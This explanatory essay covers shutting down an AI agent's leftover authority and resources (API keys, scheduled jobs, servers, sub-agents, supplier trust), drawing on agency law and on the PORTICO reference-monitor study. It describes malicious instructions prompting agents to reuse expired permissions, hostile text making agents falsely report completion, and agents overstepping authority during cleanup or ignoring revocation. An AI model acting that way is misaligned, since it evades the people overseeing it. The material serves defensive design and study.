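# Closing down an AI agent's authority and resources when its task ends

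## What an AI agent can leave live, and who must close it

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person and plans and carries out the steps towards it with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a request for a travel plan with text, an agent can book the flight and pay for it. To do this, it needs access to other companies' systems through keys, accounts, payment details and standing arrangements. When the task ends or somebody abandons it halfway, the agent may stop while that access keeps working. Closing down an agent means finding and ending all such access and settling who is responsible for what happened in the meantime.

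Agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, has long dealt with a similar problem. Brokers, buyers and employees also leave their posts with keys they still hold and customers who still trust them. Each US state has its own agency law, and courts look for guidance to a shared summary, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. The rules concern the agent, the principal and third parties. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, such as a shop owner who sends an assistant to buy stock. A third party is anyone else the agent deals with, such as the wholesaler who sells the stock, or an online service.

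Actual authority is the power to act that the principal has given the agent, as the agent reasonably understands it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells an assistant to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The assistant has authority to hire a $95 courier, even though nobody named that courier, but hiring one for $150 exceeds that authority, and the assistant may owe the $50 difference. Apparent authority is the power to bind the principal that comes from a third party's reasonable belief that the agent has authority, if that belief traces back to the principal's own words or conduct. If a shop owner tells a wholesaler that an assistant buys for the shop, but privately forbids the assistant to buy wine, the assistant's order for wine can still bind the shop.

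An agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, an article for Stanford's legal-technology centre CodeX, give the example of a bar manager who tells a distributor that she is allowed to sign for new products. Her statement alone would not bind the bar, but the bar's decision to put her in charge of the menu might.

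AI agents add two more roles. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and gives it access. The provider is the company that supplies the agent as a product or service. The deployer is often also the principal, but not always. An airline, for example, may deploy a booking agent that travellers use.

### Why access goes on after the program stops

Programs do not share memory, even when they run on the same computer. They communicate through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format in which one program sends a request and another returns a result. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how an agent that uses an API to make a purchase or update a database changes the state of another system, a change that computer scientists call a side effect. Because that change is stored on the other company's machines, deleting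 the agent does not reverse it.

An API key is a long string of characters that a service issues to an account holder and that a program sends with its requests. Desai and Riedl note that services usually issue a key after the account holder has confirmed an email address or a credit card. The service then checks the key when it receives a request, but not whether the program that first used it still exists or the job it was created for is finished. Unless the key has an expiry date, it works for anyone who has a copy until somebody cancels it.

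Many services instead use a pair of passes, an access token and a refresh token. The access token is short-lived, often lasting about an hour. The refresh token lasts longer, and a program exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires. Waiting for the access token to expire therefore achieves little while the refresh token is valid, because any program that holds the refresh token can get a new access token. Credentials are anything a computer system accepts as proof of permission, including API keys and both kinds of token.

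A scheduled job is a stored instruction to run a program at set times, such as every night. Once the agent has written the instruction, the clock of the server or online service starts the program, whether or not the agent is still running. A rented cloud server is a computer in a data centre that the customer pays for by the hour or the second. Charges begin when the customer or the customer's agent switches the server on, and an idle server can cost as much as a busy one. In all these cases, the service holds the record that keeps the thing active, and it receives no notice that the task is over.

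### An invented example: the records move

In this invented case, a small firm wants to move its customer records from an old system to a new one. It subscribes to an AI agent from a provider, gives the agent access to both systems, a mailbox in the firm's name and the firm's payment card, and allows 14 days for the job. On day 3 the owner writes to tell a printing supplier that orders from that mailbox come from the firm. On day 14 the agent reports that every record has arrived and the program stops, but six things are still live.

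| What remains | Its use during the move | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An API key | Opened the new records system to the agent | Lets anyone who holds it read and change customer records |
| A copying job at 02:00 each night | Carried the day's changes from the old system to the new one | Signs in with the API key and may overwrite corrections that staff have made since |
| Two cloud servers | Converted the records to the new format | Cost $0.40 an hour each, $19.20 a day together |
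| A subscription to a data-checking service | Tested addresses and phone numbers | Charges $49 a month to the firm's card |
| A sub-agent | Looked for duplicate customers | Can still merge or delete records |
| The printing supplier | Printed letters to customers | Fills any order that comes from the agent's mailbox |

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent appoints to do part of its task. The servers, the subscription and the job are orphaned resources. An orphaned resource is something the agent created or opened that still runs, costs money or grants access, with nobody in charge of it.

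Over 30 days the servers cost $576 and the subscription $49, so the firm loses $625 a month until somebody checks the statement. The API key and the supplier's trust in the mailbox could do far more damage, but they cost nothing to keep, so no bill will draw attention to them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, repeats the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's warning that agents nobody can identify or turn off may end up like space junk, forgotten satellites whose collisions can lead to more collisions. The sub-agent and the job in the example could collide in this way, with the sub-agent merging duplicates by day and the job copying them back at 02:00.

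### Whether software can be an agent in law

Being an agent in the technical sense does not make a program an agent in the legal sense. Under § 1.04 of the Restatement, a principal or agent must be a person: an individual, an organisation with legal capacity, a government, or some other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. Under comment e, a computer program therefore cannot act as a principal or an agent, and "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

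That sentence opens with "at present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for a different rule as technology advances. He also observes that the comment rests on a single article from 2000 and leaves out earlier scholarship on the other side. Samir Chopra, Laurence White and Matthew Scherer are among those who challenge the Restatement. Scherer argues that agency law already allows for an actor with intelligence and discretion who may depart from instructions. By contrast, Anthony Bellia thinks a relationship between a person and a bot would not be recognisable as one between principal and agent, and Shawn Bayern thinks agency law would only complicate the law's response to unexpected acts by algorithms. Kolt mentions a possible way to reconcile these views, drawn from Chopra and White, which is to treat agency as a continuum, so that the case for applying the doctrine grows with the software's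 autonomy.

Simon Chesterman objects that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law would stop helping just where software becomes most autonomous. The problem is worse for things an agent leaves behind. Suppose the records agent were legally an agent in its own right, and its copying job damaged the new database in week six. The firm could say that the agent's authority ended on day 14. The only party left to hold liable would be a program that has no money and is no longer running.

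The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that almost every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under § 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or with another program, and two programs can do so even if no individual knew of their actions or of the terms. Stern and Greenwood regard it as well settled that shopping software can form contracts for its users in this way. Although the Act calls the program an agent, it gives the program no duties of its own, and the person who used the program is the party to the contract.

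Under § 14, if an order for 5,000 letters goes out from the mailbox in week six, the firm cannot escape the order simply because no human approved it. The section does not settle whether the mailbox still had authority to order. That is a question for agency law, and it depends on how authority ends and on what the supplier had reason to know.

### Who owes the duty to close

If software is an instrument, the simplest answer is that the firm that deployed the agent bears all the responsibility, as would someone who hired a machine and left it running. A Canadian ruling supports this view. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly indicated that a customer could have a discount. When the customer claimed it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. Desai and Riedl think companies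 will make it again, and want courts to keep rejecting it. A single civil tribunal's ruling about bad information is weak authority on a forgotten key in another country, but the same defence seems unlikely to do better there.

The problem with the deployer answer is that several parties fit the phrase "the persons who use them". *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, lists the parties whose instructions shape a single agent: the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who gave it prompts and tools, and the user. Some of them hold things that the firm cannot reach. If the provider runs the records agent on its own machines and stores refresh tokens there, the firm may have no list of those tokens and no way to delete them itself.

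Perhaps the provider, as the user's agent in law, should have the duty to close what the AI agent leaves live. A company, unlike a program, is a legal person and can be an agent. Stern and Greenwood argue that a customer could claim this relationship in court where the provider operates the software. The court would probably look at how the customer configured the agent, the terms the customer accepted, and what third parties heard about the provider's authority. If the claim succeeded, the provider would owe a fiduciary duty, meaning it would have to act in the customer's best interests within the scope of the relationship. Leaving a live key to the customer's database would seem to breach that duty.

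Stern and Greenwood report that some terms of service already state an agency relationship, and they suggest that providers who accept some fiduciary duties may win customers' trust. They add that a provider may prefer to present itself as an independent contractor, if its terms and its dealings with the customer fit that description. Two firms using identical software could therefore have different rights because their terms of service differ.

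*Agents Aren't Agents* distinguishes three cases. A person who asks a chatbot for cheap flights has no agency relationship with anyone, because the request affects no third party. A person who books through an airline's own AI agent is at best the third party in the transaction. An author whose literary agency pitches manuscripts with AI is the principal, and the literary agency is the agent. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement in this third kind of case makes the service provider the legal agent, fully responsible for what the software does. It also warns that contracts can modify an agent's duties, and that providers often use arbitration clauses and liability caps to limit what a customer can recover.

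The paper's closest example to the records agent is a coding tool that updates a user's blog under the user's own name, which the paper classes as no agency at all. The records agent likewise worked through the firm's mailbox and card, so on that reasoning the duty returns to the firm. This classification is open to doubt, because a human purchasing clerk also orders in her employer's name and is legally an agent. A court could rule either way, and the outcome might well depend on the provider's terms.

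A third approach uses agency law as a design standard for the software and leaves open whether the law binds the software directly. Desai and Riedl treat the law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and insist that it applies to software only by analogy. Kolt uses it as an analytic lens and likewise does not examine whether it legally governs AI agents. Desai and Riedl list a human agent's duties, which include staying within actual authority, passing information to the principal, and keeping the principal's property separate and accounted for. The practical advantage is that a human agent can neglect these duties, while a developer can build software that reports what it does and, in their comparison, has little room to disobey. For record-keeping, this would mean that the agent logs every key, job, server and subscription when it opens them, and marks each one with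 the task it serves.

The two articles disagree about how much of this the existing infrastructure already supplies. Desai and Riedl strongly emphasize the checks in online commerce. In one of their examples, an agent tries to buy a rare book that a pricing algorithm has pushed to $24 million, and the user's card company declines the payment. In another, the buyer of a record player has set an alert for any transaction above $250 and can ask the card company to stop the purchase.

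These checks work well against large mistakes but do much less about leftovers. A $49 charge would never trigger a $250 alert, and the servers would trigger it only when a month's bill arrived. The API key passes authentication every night because authentication confirms who holds a credential without checking whether the holder's task is over.

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual means of governing agents, have no simple counterparts for software. He calls for new infrastructure: identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time surveillance of what it does, and logs. Desai and Riedl object that his principles are not specific enough for engineers to build from. They have a point about closing down, since a log that records conversations but omits the identifiers of keys and servers would be of little use. Kolt also addresses who pays when software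 falls short of a design standard, which the standard itself cannot settle. He proposes to look at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it.

That test divides the work in the example sensibly. The firm can cancel the subscription and write to the supplier, while the provider can delete the tokens on its own machines and stop a sub-agent that runs there. This is the most attractive of the answers, but it has the least legal support. Kolt offers it as a criterion for a future liability regime, and no court is bound to adopt it.

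### The objection from loyalty and damages

Any attempt to apply agency law to software faces the objection that software can neither owe loyalty nor pay damages. The rules discipline human agents because people fear losing money, work and reputation. A program has no such fears and no assets for a court to take. Giving it assets would not help. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt cites, points out that software that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, and agency law exists to control such conflicts.

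*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent's loyalty is always divided, because trainers, providers and users all impose rules on it and a developer's instructions override the user's. Desai and Riedl find the same order in a specification that OpenAI published in February 2025, which ranks the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. The program also cannot be a legal sub-agent of its provider. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, a sub-agent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. Software cannot be personally liable, and it cannot reliably put the principal's interests first.

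One reply is to accept all this and put the duty on a person. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, quoted by Kolt, argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human agent. Companies can pay damages, and the prospect of paying can deter them.

Desai and Riedl would instead build loyalty into the agent. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they would add loyalty and disclosure. They imagine an agent with a budget of $450 that buys a record player for $350 when another shop sells the same model for $300, because the agent's provider has a deal with the more expensive shop. The agent was helpful and stayed within its budget, but the user still lost $50. Closing down creates the same conflict of interest, because a provider that earns money for every month a subscription runs, or every hour a server is on, gains when nobody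 remembers to cancel.

Kolt also observes that the problem with human agents is mostly motivation, whereas with AI agents it is often competence, which weakens the objection somewhat. A forgotten key is a problem of competence, because deleting it requires a complete list and the right permissions but no loyalty. The objection still holds where closing requires judgement on the principal's behalf, such as whether to let the copying job run one more night because the last batch of records has not arrived. Somebody who can answer for the result should be available for decisions like that.

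### What holds on every view

Under all of these positions, the duty belongs to a legal person, whether the firm, the provider or both, and not to the program. A message from the agent that it has cleaned up is therefore evidence at most, and the responsible person still has to check it. In ordinary agency law, an agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. When the appointing agent is a program, that responsibility has to pass to a person behind it.

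The firm should also act as though the whole duty were its own, because the charges go to its card, the records concern its customers, and the orders are in its name. If a court later held that the provider was the firm's agent in law, the firm would gain a claim against the provider, but that would not release it from its obligations to the supplier. Pursuing the claim would be slow, and a liability cap may reduce its value, whereas the firm can cancel a key in minutes.

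Only the provider can close some things, and the theories differ about why it must. If the software is merely the firm's tool, the provider's obligation may come only from the contract. If the provider is an agent, it already has a duty, which the contract can widen or narrow. On the design approach, the contract is the natural place to write down the specification. These are all reasons to settle the matter before the task begins, with a clause that names the tokens, sub-agents and stored data on the provider's side and gives a date for their removal. Human agents owe their principals an account of what they did with the principal's property, and whoever answers for an AI agent will need the same information. It is better to keep a running record as the agent opens things, because reconstructing one later is far harder.

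The supplier is a special case because no technical step fully deals with it. It trusts the mailbox because of the letter the owner wrote on day 3. Shutting the mailbox stops new orders from that address, but it doesn't inform the supplier that the arrangement is over. The supplier may still act on orders it already has or on a message that looks like the earlier ones. The firm has to tell the supplier that the arrangement has ended, because the firm gave it the reason to rely on the agent.

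## When the agent's authority ends

The records agent had 14 days for its job and reported success on day 14, so its work ended at the deadline. If the last record had arrived on day 9 instead, the firm would need to know whether the agent could still properly sign in to the records system on day 10, and who would be responsible for any damage it did there. Both answers depend on when the agent's actual authority ended.

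Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority depends on its reasonable belief at the time of each act. DeMott (2015), who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that the agent must read its instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. On this view, an instruction from day 1 may no longer apply by day 10, even if nobody has withdrawn it.

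### The events that end authority

Authority most often ends because the agent has finished the work. Section 201 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872 (India Code) lists completion of the business among the events that end an agency. The Restatement has no separate heading for completion, but under § 3.09 authority ends as the principal and agent agreed, or when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, notes that authority for a single act ends once the agent has done it, without any need for notice. An agent engaged to move the records once would therefore have no authority to move another batch a month later, even if both systems still accepted its key.

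The agent's authority also ends without notice when an agreed time limit expires. If the firm allowed 14 days, authority ends on day 14 even if half the records are still in the old system, and the agent needs a new instruction to continue.

When changed circumstances end the agent's authority, the agent has to work that out for itself. Suppose that on day 6 an email arrives in the agent's mailbox saying that the firm has chosen a different records system. Nobody has told the agent to stop, but a sensible agent would see that the firm no longer wants the move. The test in § 3.09 is what the agent should reasonably conclude, so an agent that overlooks the obvious still loses its authority. This ground works poorly for software because it depends on inference. A language model may well draw the right inference if it reads the email, but the copying job can't, and it will run the same instruction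 every night.

The principal can also revoke authority, and the agent can renounce it. Under § 3.10 either takes effect when the other party has notice. In an illustration to § 208 of the Indian Act, a principal posts a letter revoking an agent's authority to sell goods, but the agent sells them before the letter arrives. The sale binds the principal, and the agent earns the agreed 5 per cent commission. A principal can revoke authority by conduct too. Under § 207, an owner who empowers an agent to let a house and then lets it himself has implicitly revoked the agent's authority.

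Renunciation likewise has to reach the principal. If an AI agent crashes or gives up on day 5 without telling the firm, the firm cannot treat the silence as a renunciation. Formally, the agent's authority probably continues until the deadline or until circumstances end it.

The remaining grounds concern the parties. When an individual principal dies, the agent's authority ends only once the agent has notice of the death. Williston recorded a harsher rule, under which death seemed to end the agent's power even if nobody knew of it. He added that several courts had come to require notice because of the hardship. The Restatement also requires notice for permanent loss of capacity, although a written instrument can make the authority survive it. For a company, § 3.07 ends authority when the company ceases to exist or begins a process that will end its existence, unless other law provides otherwise,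 and it states no notice condition. If a court treated the provider of the records agent as the firm's agent in law, the provider's authority could end on the day its winding-up began, while its machines still held working refresh tokens. Statutes can add further grounds.

What counts as notice to software is less clear. If the program is only the firm's tool, there is no legal agent to notify, and the firm just has to switch it off. If the provider is the legal agent, it is safer to notify the provider directly, because a message typed into the program's chat window might not reach anyone there. Neither message would stop the copying job, because it doesn't check for messages.

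The technical record does not show when the agent's authority ended either. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anybody validly granted it. If the agent finished on day 9 and signed in on day 10, the access log would show an ordinary, successful sign-in.

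### Revoking authority in breach of contract

Even if a contract promises that an agent will keep its authority for a year, the principal can revoke it after a month, and the agent can claim only damages. Section 3.10 applies "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. Lord Sumption (2016), in *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited*, gave the UK Supreme Court's reasons for the same rule. An agent can commit the principal as if the principal had agreed personally, which makes the relationship one of confidence and loyalty. Courts do not order people to continue such a relationship, and letting an agent keep using revoked authority would have the same effect as such an order.

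In that case Angove's, an Australian winemaker, sold wine to British retailers through an English agent, D&D Wines. D&D went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 21 April 2012, when two retailers still owed A$874,928.81. Two days later Angove's gave notice ending D&D's authority to collect the money. D&D's liquidators objected that D&D needed this authority to recover its commission. The Supreme Court held that the notice had taken effect at once. The practical lesson for a firm with an annual contract for an AI agent is that it need not leave access open while the two sides argue about the remaining fees.

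A principal who revokes an agent's authority may owe compensation, and revocation does not undo what the agent has already done. Under §§ 205 and 206 of the Indian Act, a principal who ends a fixed-period agency early without sufficient cause owes compensation, and one who fails to give reasonable notice must make good the resulting damage. Section 204 protects an agent who has already taken on obligations. If an agent has bought 1,000 bales of cotton in its own name and is personally liable for the price, the principal cannot revoke its authority to pay for them out of the principal's money. The principal can revoke that authority if the agent bought the cotton in the principal's name without becoming personally liable. By the same reasoning, a firm that authorised its provider to rent servers in the provider's own name, and to pay for them from the firm's money, could not revoke that authority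 and leave the provider with the bill for hours already used.

A power given as security is the main exception to free revocation. It resembles an agent's authority in form but protects the holder's own interest or a third person's. In the Indian Act's example, a merchant has advanced money against 1,000 bales of cotton and may sell them to repay himself. The owner cannot revoke that authority, and the owner's death or insanity does not end it. Under Sumption's test, the parties must have agreed that the authority would be irrevocable and intended it to secure a proprietary interest or a debt. A wish to go on earning commission is not enough, though a debt for commission already earned may be. Under § 3.13 of the Restatement, such a power ends when, for example, the debtor discharges the secured obligation or the beneficiary surrenders the power. An AI provider's interest in next month's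 subscription fee would fail Sumption's test. A lender whose software collects a borrower's invoices to repay a loan might pass it, so anyone closing down a payment agent should check for a security agreement before treating the access as revocable.

### What happens to a sub-agent's authority

An agent may appoint a sub-agent only if it has authority to do so. Under section 210 of the Indian Act, when an agent's authority ends, so does the authority of every sub-agent it appointed. This rule is subject to the Act's other rules on termination, including § 208, under which termination does not affect an agent until the agent knows of it. A human sub-agent who does not know of the termination can therefore still act with authority, so someone has to tell each sub-agent.

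The Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules that parties to a cross-border contract can adopt, lead to a similar result through a different rule. UNIDROIT, the intergovernmental institute that drafted the Principles, covers agents in *Chapter 2*. According to the official comment on sub-agents, a sub-agent's act binds the principal only if it falls within both the agent's own authority and the authority the agent passed on. Once the agent's authority has ended, the sub-agent's ordinary acts no longer meet the first condition, although the Principles protect a third party who had no reason to know that it had ended.

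The Indian rule does not cover everyone an agent brings in to help. Under § 194, a person whom the agent names to act for the principal is the principal's own agent, not a sub-agent. In the Act's illustration, a solicitor instructed to sell an estate names an auctioneer, who then acts for the owner. Section 210 would not end the auctioneer's authority when the solicitor's ended. If the records agent had engaged an outside data-cleaning company to act for the firm, the firm might have to revoke that company's authority separately.

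The sub-agent that looks for duplicate customers is software, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. They suggest it should stop when the records agent's task ends. Stopping it is a separate technical step, because it may have its own credentials and may receive no signal that the task has ended.

### Whether cleaning up is still authorised

If authority ends when the last record arrives, an agent that then switches off its servers may be acting without authority. The law partly addresses this with residual authority, which is limited and may survive termination so that the agent can protect the principal from harm. Under article 2.2.10(2) of the UNIDROIT Principles, a former agent may still take steps "necessary to prevent harm" to the principal. In the official illustration, an agent buys perishable goods and then learns that the principal has died. The agent may resell the goods or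 store them in a suitable warehouse.

Section 209 of the Indian Act applies only when the principal dies or becomes of unsound mind, but it then requires the agent to take all reasonable steps, on behalf of the principal's representatives, to protect and preserve the interests entrusted to it. If the owner of a one-person business died while an agent was keeping the only backup of the customer records, switching everything off at once could be the wrong response.

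On day 15 of the records example, the UNIDROIT rule gives the agent some support for switching off the two idle servers, because they are still running up charges. Deleting them is harder to justify, because their disks may hold the only converted copy of records that failed to arrive. Stopping the servers but keeping their disks ends most of the charges and is the closest equivalent to putting the goods in a warehouse.

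The word "necessary" limits the rule further when the principal is alive and easy to reach. If the owner can answer an email within an hour, and the servers cost only 80 cents to run in that time, acting before the reply is probably not necessary. Section 214 of the Indian Act similarly requires an agent still in office to use reasonable diligence, in cases of difficulty, to contact the principal and obtain instructions. But if all customer records were set to be deleted automatically in the next five minutes, stopping the deletion could be necessary even before anybody replied.

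The Restatement's rules on termination contain no clause like article 2.2.10(2), and § 8.09 limits an agent to acts within its actual authority, so a deployer in the United States would be unwise to rely on residual authority for routine closing down. Making the closing part of the task is better, because the agent then does it before its authority ends. The firm could write that the job is complete only when the records have arrived, the agent has closed the items on its own list, and the owner has received a report. Section 188 of the Indian Act supports including these steps even without express words, since it extends authority to do an act to every lawful thing necessary for doing it, but a written instruction avoids having to argue the point.

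Cleaning up becomes new unauthorised action when the agent goes beyond what it opened. It might delete a third server because it has no recent traffic, when the accounts department needs that server at the end of the quarter. It might merge the remaining duplicate customers, which continues the old task, or issue itself a new key to finish cleaning. These acts can look protective, but they change property the firm never entrusted to the agent or give it more access than it had. A sensible limit is that the agent may close items it opened for the task, may not create new access, and must ask before destroying data.

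Express revocation needs a stricter rule than Article 2.2.10(2), which applies however the authority ended. On its wording, an agent could keep acting to prevent harm after the principal had told it to stop. A human professional might use that freedom well, but if an AI agent had it, a mistaken or manipulated judgement that harm was near would defeat the revocation. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a protected right for users to operate their online accounts through AI agents, and excludes automation that violates revocation. On the same principle, an agent told to stop should report what remains open and leave it to a person who has authority to close it.

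### Choosing the event that closes a permission

Legal standards such as "should reasonably conclude" leave room for argument later, but a computer system needs a definite event to end an agent's authority. The events usually used correspond roughly to the legal grounds. Passing tests and the user's acceptance show that the work is done, a deadline is an agreed time limit, and a long silence may mean that the principal has lost interest. Any of them can close a permission at the wrong time, as the records example shows.

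| Closing event | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | The test counts the records but does not compare their contents, so errors remain | A faulty test never passes, and access stays open |
| The user accepts the work | The owner accepts after a quick look, before staff find missing records | The owner is satisfied but never confirms it |
| A deadline | The old system is down for two days, and the move is incomplete on day 14 | The move finishes on day 9, leaving five days of unneeded access |
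| No activity for 24 hours | The agent is waiting over a weekend for an answer from staff | The 02:00 copying job signs in every night and restarts the count |

People notice when access closes too early because the work stops, but when it closes too late, everything appears normal. This is a reason to accept some early closing, provided a person can quickly restore access. For the records move, it is probably best to close access when a full comparison of the records succeeds or on day 14, whichever comes first. Inactivity is a poor main test here because the agent's leftover job would keep the system looking active.

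An agent's announcement that it has finished should not be enough to end its authority. The agent may be mistaken, and hostile text in a file or web page can lead it to say that a task is complete or that it still needs access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a security system for coding agents, which does not rely on the agent's word alone. The paper's title refers to technical permissions that remain usable after the reason for them has gone, not to a third party's belief that an agent still has authority.

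### PORTICO's timeout repair

PORTICO is a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every action must pass before it takes effect. Before the task starts, somebody writes a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each temporary permission, and what is always forbidden. In the paper's running example, a coding agent has to add an optional timeout, the time a program waits for an answer before it gives up. The setting starts in the API file and has to pass into the serialization file, which the agent may open only after requesting access.

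At the start, the agent can use the API file, the test for that file and the program that runs the test. It then tries to read some packaging notes, but the monitor blocks this because the contract forbids those notes and no request could unlock them. Next the agent asks for the serialization file. The contract allows this request, so the monitor issues handles, which are opaque references that work only for this task, this file, the permitted kind of action and the current period of permission. The request doesn't open the file itself, so on its next step the agent uses one handle to read the file and another to edit it.

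When the relevant tests pass, the monitor cancels the permission, and the agent can access only the files it had at the start. If the agent tries to use an old handle, the monitor rejects the handle as stale. A second attempt to read the packaging notes also fails, as the first did, because they were never part of the task.

The closing event is trustworthy because the monitor runs the tests and reads the result itself. PORTICO also accepts a change of phase recorded by the workflow software, and an authenticated approval or revocation by a human. If the agent writes that a subgoal is complete, the monitor logs the sentence and changes nothing. Only a new trusted event, such as human approval or a new phase of the task, can reopen a closed permission.

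Santos-Grueiro also states the closing rule formally. Let α be one particular temporary permission, and let V_t be the set of permissions the agent can use at turn t. If c is the first turn after the monitor has processed the closing event, then

α ∉ V_t for every t ≥ c.

The agent may later receive permission for the same file, but only as a new permission with a new handle. Whenever the agent attempts an action, the monitor checks that no general prohibition applies, that the current phase allows the action, and that the permission either was in the starting set or comes from a grant that is still open.

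In law, a principal's revocation takes effect when the agent has notice, but PORTICO's closure has the advantage of working whether or not the language model has registered it. The model may still have the file's name and try to open the file, but the attempt fails without a live handle.

### What the tests found

To isolate the effect of closing, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that had the same starting permissions and issued the same temporary ones at the same turns, but never cancelled them. Both systems completed all 10 runs and stayed within the task's limits before closure. After closure, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission, while the other system allowed all 10. This is strong evidence that cancelling the permission caused the difference. The test does not estimate how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use, because it deliberately produced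 the reuse and Santos-Grueiro treats the repeated runs as checks of reproducibility, not as independent samples.

Six further live tests covered actions that change something, namely writing files, altering a code repository's version-control data and sending data over a network. In each, the language model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a temporary permission properly, then received a malicious instruction to use it again after closure. PORTICO blocked all six late actions, while the system without cancellation carried them all out.

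A third system showed the agent a wide menu of actions but applied PORTICO's rules when the agent tried to carry one out. It also blocked all six, which suggests that the protection comes from checking actions when the agent attempts them. Hiding expired options had less consistent effects. In one set of tests it reduced forbidden attempts from 84 to 67, but in another the agent made 48 with PORTICO and 39 with the wide menu.

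Closing permissions also prevented some work from being completed. In a supplementary set of tests on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while a system that kept permissions open for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed access too soon or gave no trusted way to renew it, and to agents that failed to ask again. In the main set of real-project tests, however, every system completed all 14 tasks. The amount of legitimate work lost may therefore depend on how well the closing event is chosen.

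The guarantee assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor's catalogue of tools correctly describes what each command does. If the closing event arrives after the monitor approves an action but before the action takes effect, the system has to check the handle again, or the action will go through on an expired permission.

The task contract must also be correct. When Santos-Grueiro introduced errors into the contract for the timeout repair, PORTICO enforced them. Without the rule for the serialization file, the agent could not finish its work. When the contract made that file available from the start, there was no temporary permission to close. When it wrongly allowed the packaging notes, the agent could read them. The main tests used the same contracts for scoring, so zero violations shows that PORTICO enforced its contracts, not that the contracts described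 what a user would want. Separate scoring files, which the monitor never read, covered behaviour after closure.

Santos-Grueiro did not test PORTICO on databases or connections to online business services, which are the records agent's main tools. A monitor could refuse that agent's next request on day 14, but the records system would still accept the API key from any other program. The copying job signs in directly with that key at 02:00, so closing the agent's permission in the monitor would not stop it.

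## Listing what the agent opened and choosing the order of closing

To stop the 02:00 copying job, the firm has to know that the job exists, which account holds its schedule and which key it uses. These facts may be hard to recover by day 14, because the agent's working notes can be lost when the program stops and staff may never have seen the schedule.

The firm therefore needs a register, a list that starts on day 1 and gains an entry whenever the agent opens something or receives access. Each entry covers a single key, job, server, account or delegation, and gives its owner, its purpose, an expiry date and instructions for closing it. The owner should be a named person. *Credentials Residue*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, warns that without a named owner an agent's resources remain after every reorganisation and end up belonging to nobody. The purpose lets somebody who joined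 later judge whether anyone still needs the item. The expiry date limits the damage if everybody forgets the item. The closing instructions should include the item's identifier and the account that can delete it, so that a stranger could follow them.

Delegations belong in the register even when no computer system records them, because nobody can check whether an order stayed within a delegation that was never written down. The only evidence of the owner's letter to the printing supplier, for example, may be a copy in a sent-mail folder. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action of an agent to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all of this.

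In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries say an agent should delegate only with approval, an expiry timer and a recorded grant chain (who passed which permission to whom). They also advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs. The same restriction suits the register, because an agent that fails to delete a server may also fail to list it, and hostile instructions in an email could lead it to leave an entry out.

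Putting a small program between the agent and the cloud account is safer. When the agent asks for a server, the program writes an entry in the list, rents the server and then adds the server's identifier to the entry. If the program crashes halfway, the firm has at worst an incomplete entry, which prompts somebody to look for the server. If the program rented the server first, a crash could leave a server with no entry.

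The six agencies would go further and refuse access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. A firm can enforce this on its own systems, but it cannot stop an outside data-checking service from opening an account for anyone with a working card number.

### What a later search misses

A firm that kept no register can still search its tags, bills and access logs. A tag is a label on a cloud resource, such as the name of the agent that created it, and one query can list everything with the same label. The query misses anything the agent left unlabelled. It also misses everything outside the cloud account, which in the records example means the subscription, the sub-agent on the provider's machines and the supplier's trust in the mailbox. Adding labels later helps little, because somebody would first have to find the resources.

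Listing what was opened is harder for an AI agent than for ordinary software, whose developers often list its resources in configuration files. An agent opens things while it runs, and those files don't include them. *Credentials Residue* estimates that perhaps a fifth of what an agent creates disappears with its code, but gives no measurements to support the figure.

The two servers and the $49 subscription appear on bills, but only late, and a subscription with an annual fee might not appear again for a year. A bill also shows which service charged the card but not which task it was for, so the bookkeeper may assume that a colleague still uses the service. The API key and the supplier's trust never appear on a bill.

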